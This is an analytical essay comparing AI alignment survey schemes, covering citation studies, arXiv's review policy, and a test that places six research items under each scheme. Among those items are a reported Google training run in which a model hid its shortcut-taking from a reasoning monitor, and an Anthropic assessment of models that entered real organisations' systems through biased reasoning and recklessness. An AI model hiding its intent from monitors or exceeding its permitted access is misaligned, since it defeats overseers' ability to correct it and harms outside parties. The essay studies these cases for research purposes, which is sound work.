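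Chu and Evans measured how stable the canon was by ranking each subject's 50 most-cited papers and correlating the ranking with the next year's. The predicted correlation was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The less-cited half of papers saw their share of citations fall from 43.7% to just over 20%.

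Size may not be the main cause, since fields usually grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its important works for good reasons. Chu and Evans say in their *Supplementary Information* that they cannot rule this out directly. When they compared each subject with itself and controlled for calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, much less than the gap between 0.25 and 0.74, so most of the gap seems to come from time or from differences between subjects.

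There is better evidence that overload affects individual readers. A study that followed the same electrical engineering authors over time found that when the field was ten times larger, an author's citation was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1% of papers. Experienced researchers changed their habits too, so the effect does not depend on newcomers learning a fixed canon.

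Two of Chu and Evans's six predictions use a "disruption" index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the works it built on. By this index, the predicted share of disruptive papers fell from 49% in a field with 1,000 new papers a year to 13% in one with 100,000. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that the general growth in citations distorts the index. If so, the apparent fall in disruptive work may partly result from that distortion, but the findings on rankings and citation shares would be unaffected because they do not use the index.

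Alignment is much smaller than the subjects in which Chu and Evans found the most rigid canons. But most alignment papers also belong to artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects in their data, and a researcher who tries to keep up with both has the larger field's reading load. Chu and Evans did not study small subfields, so their results don't show whether the rigidity of a subfield's canon depends on its own size or on the size of the field it belongs to.

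### Whether alignment surveys would have the same effect

Most alignment surveys begin as uninvited preprints, which probably weakens their effect. McMahan and McFarland's matched comparison measures what an Annual Reviews article adds beyond similar articles published elsewhere, and a preprint survey is more like those other articles. However, Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* quotes a commentator who thinks a complete paper on arXiv can confer status in computer science and AI. A survey with 25 authors, most of them at a leading university, may therefore look authoritative without an invitation.

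Alignment also has several competing surveys, which could further reduce citations to the individual papers they cite. McMahan told Times Higher Education, in *Literature reviews 'poach attention' from original research* (2021), that a paper loses more citations when several reviews cite it. The effect on the field's structure depends on whether the surveys agree. In 2023, Shen and colleagues put outer and inner alignment at the centre, while Ji and colleagues tried to replace that division, so a newcomer who read both would learn that the structure was in dispute. But the lists of unsolved problems share authors and sources, so together they could strengthen a framing.

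Some of the alignment literature is in forum posts and blogs that citation databases don't cover, which makes the effect harder to measure. A study based on Web of Science would miss some of the works that lose or gain attention. The effect may also be weaker in alignment, where people cite many preprints and conference papers, because in McMahan and McFarland's model the loss was considerably smaller for papers whose references went mostly to works outside the database. For forum posts the loss could be greater, since academics can cite a survey instead.

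Rapid turnover in alignment research limits how long a survey can affect the papers it cites. McMahan and McFarland followed research areas for seven years after a review, whereas Ji and colleagues expected alignment frameworks to become outdated within a few years. A paper on a superseded training method will lose citations whether or not a survey mentions it. But a survey's headings can outlast the papers under them. Shen and colleagues built two chapters on terms from a 2019 paper, although most methods in the longer chapter were newer than those terms.

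Annual Reviews articles tended to cover young areas made up of active clusters with few connections between them. Alignment is similar, with separate groups working on reward models, adversarial attacks, the theory of agents, and fairness, so a survey that connected them could strongly affect which works outsiders read.

Even a perfect replication in alignment would not show whether researchers had adopted a survey's scheme, because co-citation tracks papers, not headings. Researchers might adopt a survey's choice of central papers and ignore its scheme, or repeat the four RICE principles without reading any of the papers behind them.

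### A growing supply of surveys

The number of surveys has grown quickly. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, searched arXiv's computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 for titles with words such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy", and found 10,063. The number rose every year, and faster from about 2022. Three programs that estimate how much of a text AI wrote all gave sharply rising scores after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Lin and colleagues compare this growth to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a website with requests.

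More surveys do not necessarily mean more points of view. Lin and colleagues sampled surveys on similar topics from each year and found that the overlap between their reference lists was below 40% before 2022 and above 60% afterwards. They also report that many of the surveys they suspected of being AI-generated copied existing classifications, sometimes from Wikipedia. Several surveys of vision transformers, a type of network that processes images, divided the subject in nearly the same way.

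If alignment surveys followed this pattern, an early scheme could spread through texts whose authors had never compared it with an alternative. The evidence is suggestive at best. Lin and colleagues give few details of their samples, and reference lists might also converge because a growing field has a more stable canon, as Chu and Evans would predict. People also copied one another's headings long before 2022.

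In October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that reviews and position papers in computer science must pass peer review and be accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. It described the change as stricter enforcement of an existing rule. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it receives hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

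Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested the reasoning behind the rule. They used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, counting position papers as reviews, and estimated that arXiv received about 12,000 reviews and 141,000 other computer science papers in 2025. A commercial detector flagged 43% of the reviews and 23% of the other papers as probably or possibly AI-generated. Even so, reviews accounted for only about 4,800 flagged papers, compared with 26,800 of other kinds.

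These figures probably overstate how many papers AI wrote in full. When Elazar and Antoniak ran the detector on the complete text of 430 papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58%. The comparison between reviews and other papers is more reliable than either percentage.

The rule also affects some subjects much more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49% of the Computers and Society category, which includes research on fairness and accountability, but only 2% of computer vision. Alignment surveys that start from people and institutions may therefore be harder to post on arXiv than papers on new training methods. By July 2026, according to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv had also begun to threaten authors with a year's suspension for submitting unchecked AI output in any kind of paper. This policy addresses the larger group that Elazar and Antoniak identified.

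If arXiv's review rule had applied from the start, Ji and colleagues would probably have had to wait about two years to post their survey, until a journal had accepted it, and IBM's writers could not have cited the preprint in 2024. Such a delay would slow the spread of new schemes, good or bad. The rule could also concentrate influence, because the surveys that passed peer review would have fewer rivals and more authority, making them more like the reviews that McMahan and McFarland studied.

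### How to find out what newcomers learn

None of these studies observed newcomers to alignment. Lin and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that early-career researchers may struggle to tell which surveys to trust and may wrongly conclude that a subject has no open questions left. Citations come from people who already write papers, so they don't measure what a student learns from a first survey. Asking researchers which survey they read first would not show how it influenced them, because someone already interested in training methods is more likely to choose a survey of those methods.

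An experiment could separate the effect of the headings from the reader's interests. Researchers would recruit several hundred people about to start an introductory course on AI safety and give them all the same 30 summaries of alignment papers. One group, chosen at random, would read the summaries under the RICE headings, another under the parts of the alignment cycle, and another under outer and inner alignment. A control group would read them in random order with no headings.

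A week later, everyone would sort 30 new abstracts into as many piles as they liked and name the piles. Thirty abstracts make 435 pairs. For each pair, the researchers would check whether a participant had put the two together and whether the assigned scheme would have done so. The effect of the headings would be

effect = A_scheme − A_control

where A_scheme is the average share of the 435 pairs on which people who read a scheme agree with it, and A_control is the same share for people who read no headings. The control group is necessary because some abstracts are so similar that almost anyone would put them together.

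Participants would also list the field's main unsolved problems. All the groups would have read the same summaries, so if people who read the RICE version mentioned governance less often than people who read the alignment cycle version, the headings would have affected what they noticed. To test whether caveats help, half of the people in each group with headings would also read a sentence calling the scheme one group's proposal. Everyone would then say whether they think researchers agree on how to divide the field.

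The researchers would repeat the tests six months later, after the participants had taken the course and read other things. If the groups then sorted the abstracts in similar ways, which survey people read first would matter little for those who stay in the field, though it could still matter for those who read only one, such as officials and journalists. If the groups still differed, the researchers could follow them for several more years to see whether they also chose different research topics.

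## The schemes compared on the same six pieces of research

Anyone can try a small version of that sorting experiment by placing the same pieces of research under several schemes. The results are easier to interpret after asking what is meant to be aligned under each scheme, and with what. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński posed these two questions in a paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

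### Two questions and three ideals

Alignment is a relation between two things, so calling an AI "aligned" says little until both are named. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński treat their three meanings of alignment as ideals, each with its own pair of answers:

| Ideal | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's behaviour on particular tasks, where they can measure it | The developers' intentions |
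| Social judiciousness | A system in use, together with its social setting | A moral or social standard from outside the company |
| Takeover avoidance | Whatever a very advanced future system optimizes for | Goals that do not lead it to take control |

Under task reliability, any answer that falls short of the best possible one is a small failure of alignment, so aligning a model is almost the same as making it more competent. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński classify the InstructGPT paper's use of "alignment" as task reliability.

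A system can achieve task reliability and still lack social judiciousness. A recommendation program may get as many clicks as its designers hoped for and still make its users addicted or more polarized. Some social failures come from biased or unrepresentative training data, and others come from powerful people who use a system for bad ends. These two kinds of failure need different remedies. More varied training photographs would make a face-recognition program more accurate for darker-skinned people, but would not protect them from a police force that used it unfairly.

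Takeover avoidance concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as the apparent preferences of current models. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński want researchers to name the substitute they study, for instance "preference alignment". Critics could then dispute whether a model really has preferences without also arguing about takeovers.

### Why the ideals can conflict

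One source of conflict is that some harms come from incompetence and others from competence put to the wrong use. A model that has learned crude associations from police records may make unjust predictions, and the natural remedy is a more capable model. That remedy may add to the risk of takeover, which some people fear from systems that are too capable.

Conflict also arises because developers check what a system should do more easily than what it should not do. In logic the two requirements are the same. Let D(a) mean that the system does a, and W(a) that its developers want a. Then

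∀a (D(a) → W(a)) is equivalent to ∀a (¬W(a) → ¬D(a))

Developers test the wanted behaviour on a fixed set of tasks, but they have no complete list of unwanted behaviours. A model can therefore improve at mathematics while inventing more facts. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński cite two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and o4-mini, which invented facts more often than an earlier model on a test of questions about people.

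Their discussion of flattery shows how one change can affect several aims. Suppose the medicine chatbot agrees with a patient's false theory about vaccines. Its developers could give it better access to facts so that it disagrees, but this might also make it more aware of its own situation, and it would give the company more power to override what users believe. If the developers instead made the chatbot less judgmental, it might not challenge the dangerous belief.

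### Three objections and the replies

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński consider the objection that people who disagree about alignment differ only in their values, or that one broad concept covers everything they want. They reply that the ideals are incompatible, like "red all over" and "green all over", because pursuing one can set back another. They add that the dispute is partly about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so in their view people who prioritise something else must think a takeover implausible.

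Both parts of this reply go too far. A chatbot could be accurate and fair without seeking power, whereas nothing can be red all over and green all over. The examples show that some ways of pursuing one ideal hinder another. Doctors face similar conflicts when a drug relieves pain but clouds the mind, and they still regard both comfort and clarity as parts of good care. Someone might also think a takeover is plausible but work on present harms because they know how to reduce those.

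A more modest objection is that the ideals occasionally conflict but mostly support one another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński accept that some projects, including tests by outside evaluators, serve all three. They reply that officials may still order the wrong test, and that they found no published argument that the ideals broadly agree. However, they do not count the conflicts, and most of their examples describe what an intervention "may" do.

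The last objection is that a claim about research priorities needs data, such as interviews or citation analysis. The reply is that researchers must first separate the concepts to know what to measure. This is a good reason to do the conceptual work first, and it leads to testable questions, such as whether models that are more aware of their situation are also better at deliberately doing badly on safety tests.

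### The two questions put to the schemes

This comparison uses the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues to represent the lists of unsolved problems, *On the Essence and Prospect* to represent the surveys of training methods, and the two-way review by Hua Shen and colleagues to represent the work that starts from people.

| Scheme | What people want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| RICE and the alignment cycle | The behaviour and objectives of an AI system | Human intentions and values |
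| Outer and inner alignment | The training objective, and then the trained system's own objective | The designers' intentions, and then the training objective |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' four problems | A model's objectives | Human values |
| Training methods | A language model's answers | The preferences that people express in the data |
| Two-way alignment | AI systems, and also people | Human values in one direction, AI in the other |

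Outer alignment is the match between the training objective and what people want, and inner alignment is the match between the system's learned goals and that objective. A system could therefore have perfect inner alignment with an objective that nobody should have chosen.

Surveys of training methods come closest to task reliability. Ji and colleagues define alignment broadly enough to cover all three ideals, which helps explain why they had trouble deciding whether misuse counts as misalignment. The review of bidirectional alignment is harder to match to any of the three, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński say that bidirectional alignment arguably falls outside their ideals.

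### Six items to sort

Three of the items are familiar kinds of work: RLHF, a search for jailbreaks that work on a chatbot, and a demographic bias evaluation. Such an evaluation might give a medical chatbot the same symptoms for patients from different ethnic groups and compare its advice.

The fourth piece, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is an argument about society. It describes how people could lose influence over their civilization without a sudden takeover and without AI systems coordinating to seize power. It uses "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and applies the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI.

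In their account, these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions need human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and serve it. If AI did most of this work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

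The same could happen to states. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to represent them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the trend harder to reverse. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but control less and less of the economy. In the worse one, they can no longer afford basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

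Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process. They reason from incentives, without experiments, and their argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) challenges the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

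The fifth item, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts much less often, but the share of shortcuts it took silently more than tripled. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's report saying that the run was small and that no production model came from it. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

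The result is evidence for one of the conflicts that Jha, Svarc and Bagiński describe. Citing earlier work at OpenAI, they had warned that training a model to produce unobjectionable reasoning might teach it to hide its intent. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for spotting misalignment.

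The sixth item is an assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026. In four incidents during security tests, its models entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July Anthropic had called the incidents it then knew of closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning (the models read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

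### Where each item goes

None of the surveys sorted these six items, so the placements below are one reading of the schemes' headings, and other readers could defend different ones. Each item goes under the heading that best fits its main contribution. "Several" means no single heading fits best, "loosely" means the fit is poor, and "none" means none of the scheme's main headings fits.

| Item | RICE | Alignment cycle | Outer and inner alignment | Hendrycks and colleagues | Training methods | Two-way alignment |
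|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Several: controllability, ethicality | Learning from feedback | Outer alignment | Alignment | Reinforcement learning | Building values in |
| Search for jailbreaks | Robustness | Assurance | Attacks | Robustness | None | None |
| Bias evaluation | Ethicality | Assurance | Evaluation | Alignment, loosely | None | Understanding and questioning AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Governance, loosely | None | Systemic safety, loosely | None | Changes in people and societies |
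| Google's misapplied penalty | Interpretability | Several: learning from feedback, assurance | Outer alignment | Monitoring | Reinforcement learning | Understanding and questioning AI |
| Anthropic's assessment | Several: robustness, controllability, ethicality | Assurance | Several: outer, inner, evaluation | Alignment | None | Understanding and questioning AI |

RLHF has a clear place in every scheme except RICE, where its place depends on what the raters reward. If they reward obedience, it serves controllability, and if they reward refusing to cause harm, it serves ethicality.

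A search for jailbreaks is red teaming, so it belongs to assurance in the alignment cycle. A study that trained models to resist jailbreaks would instead go under distribution shift, with adversarial training. The training-methods scheme has no place for the search because finding a weakness does not tune a model. The two-way review has no place for it either, because it excluded language-processing papers on attacks.

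The bias evaluation fits easily under ethicality, assurance or evaluation. It fits only loosely under Hendrycks and colleagues' alignment heading, which concerns a model's objectives, because a model may give worse advice to one group when its training data had too few examples of that group, without having any objective to do so. In the two-way review, the evaluation counts as an audit, which helps people to question AI.

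Gradual disempowerment does not fit under controllability, although it is about losing control. Every AI system in the scenario could obey its owner and shut down on request while people in general lost influence. Governance in the alignment cycle is a closer fit, but Ji and colleagues rely on governments to make the rules, and governments are among the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less aligned with people's interests. Systemic safety has a similar problem because it includes using machine learning to help institutions make better decisions, and an institution that decides well with AI may need people less.

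Google's case fits in every scheme, but the schemes classify it by different features. Under outer alignment, the fault is that the penalty did not express what the developers wanted. Under interpretability and monitoring, which include honesty in their respective schemes, the concern is that people can learn less from the model's reasoning. The alignment cycle separates the cause, faulty feedback, from the consequence, weaker assurance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) places the case differently again. Going by the report's contents list and the section number that Cheng gives, the passage is in the chapter on loss of control, but after the section called "Alignment Assessment".

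Anthropic's assessment is the hardest to place in the scheme built on outer and inner alignment. The instructions did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack, which points to a poor specification, an outer failure. But the models' persistence suggests a habit learned in training, which would be an inner failure. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, and a scheme that sorts failures by cause cannot classify this failure until one is found. In the alignment cycle, the assessment counts as assurance whatever the cause.

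### How often two schemes agree

The alignment cycle and Hendrycks and colleagues' list are the only schemes in the table with some place for all six items, so they are the easiest to compare. Their headings have different names, but they might still group the research in the same way. The Rand index measures this. For each pair of items, it asks whether both schemes put the two under the same heading, or both keep them apart:

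Rand index = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

Six items make 15 pairs. Google's case needs a single heading in the alignment cycle for this purpose, so suppose that it goes under learning from feedback, with RLHF. The pairs then divide as follows:

| | Together in the alignment cycle | Apart in the alignment cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Together in Hendrycks and colleagues' list | 1: bias evaluation and Anthropic | 2: RLHF and bias evaluation; RLHF and Anthropic |
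| Apart in Hendrycks and colleagues' list | 3: RLHF and Google; jailbreaks and bias evaluation; jailbreaks and Anthropic | 9 |

The two schemes agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, which gives a Rand index of 0.67. Both schemes put one of those ten pairs together and keep the other nine apart. The index is weak evidence that the schemes are similar, because schemes with several headings keep most pairs apart anyway.

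The alignment cycle and the other list agree on 10 of the 15 pairs in the table, close to the 9.6 expected by chance. The alignment cycle puts 4 pairs together and the other list puts 3 together. Shuffling the items at random, while keeping the size of every group, would produce an average of 4 × 3/15 = 0.8 pairs that both schemes put together and 15 − 4 − 3 + 0.8 = 8.8 pairs that both keep apart, for a total of 9.6 agreements.

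A reader who cares more about the consequence of Google's mistake than its cause might move that item to assurance. Both schemes would then separate Google's case from RLHF. But the alignment cycle would also group it with jailbreaks, the bias evaluation and Anthropic's assessment, while the other list keeps it apart from all three. Agreement would fall from 10 of the 15 pairs to 8, or 0.53, slightly below the 8.4 pairs expected by chance.

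Anthropic's change of mind has a smaller effect in the other direction. A reader who accepted its account from July might conclude that the models were confused by an unusual situation, and so move the assessment from alignment to robustness in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. If Google's case went back under learning from feedback, the schemes would agree on 11 pairs.

Six items chosen for their variety cannot reliably show how similar two schemes are. With so few items, moving one to another defensible heading can change the measured agreement by more than its difference from chance. A serious comparison would need perhaps a hundred papers, several people sorting them independently, and a rule for items that fit under more than one heading.

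### Shared and separate omissions

The schemes most often leave out harm that arises from many AI systems together while each does what its owner wants. Gradual disempowerment has no place in RICE, in the survey built on outer and inner alignment, or among the training methods, and it fits two other schemes only loosely. The schemes come from different groups and use different vocabularies, but in all of them the thing to align is a model, a system or its objective. Someone who starts from one of these schemes therefore has no obvious reason to ask whether an economy is aligned.

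Two-way alignment has a heading for changes in society, under the direction called "aligning humans to AI". Changes that Kulveit and colleagues regard as a loss of human influence are therefore listed with training courses and new ways of working, as ways people adapt.

No scheme in the table has a heading for containment either. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, a precaution that would not have made the models any better aligned. Controllability and monitoring come closest, but controllability describes how a system responds to people, and monitoring is about noticing a problem. The gap comes partly from the choice of examples, since the Singapore documents make control one of their main areas and Google gives "AI Control" its own section, separate from model training.

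Two of the schemes omit jailbreaks, for different reasons. Jailbreaks would fit under the two-way review's existing headings, but they were left out when its papers were selected. The survey of training methods has no heading that covers them and would need a new one.

The training-methods scheme is the only one with no place for either the bias evaluation or Anthropic's assessment. It can cover one part of Anthropic's work, the finding that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, but not the investigation that showed why such training was needed. This gap is the easiest for a newcomer to fill because every other scheme in the table has a heading for tests of finished models.
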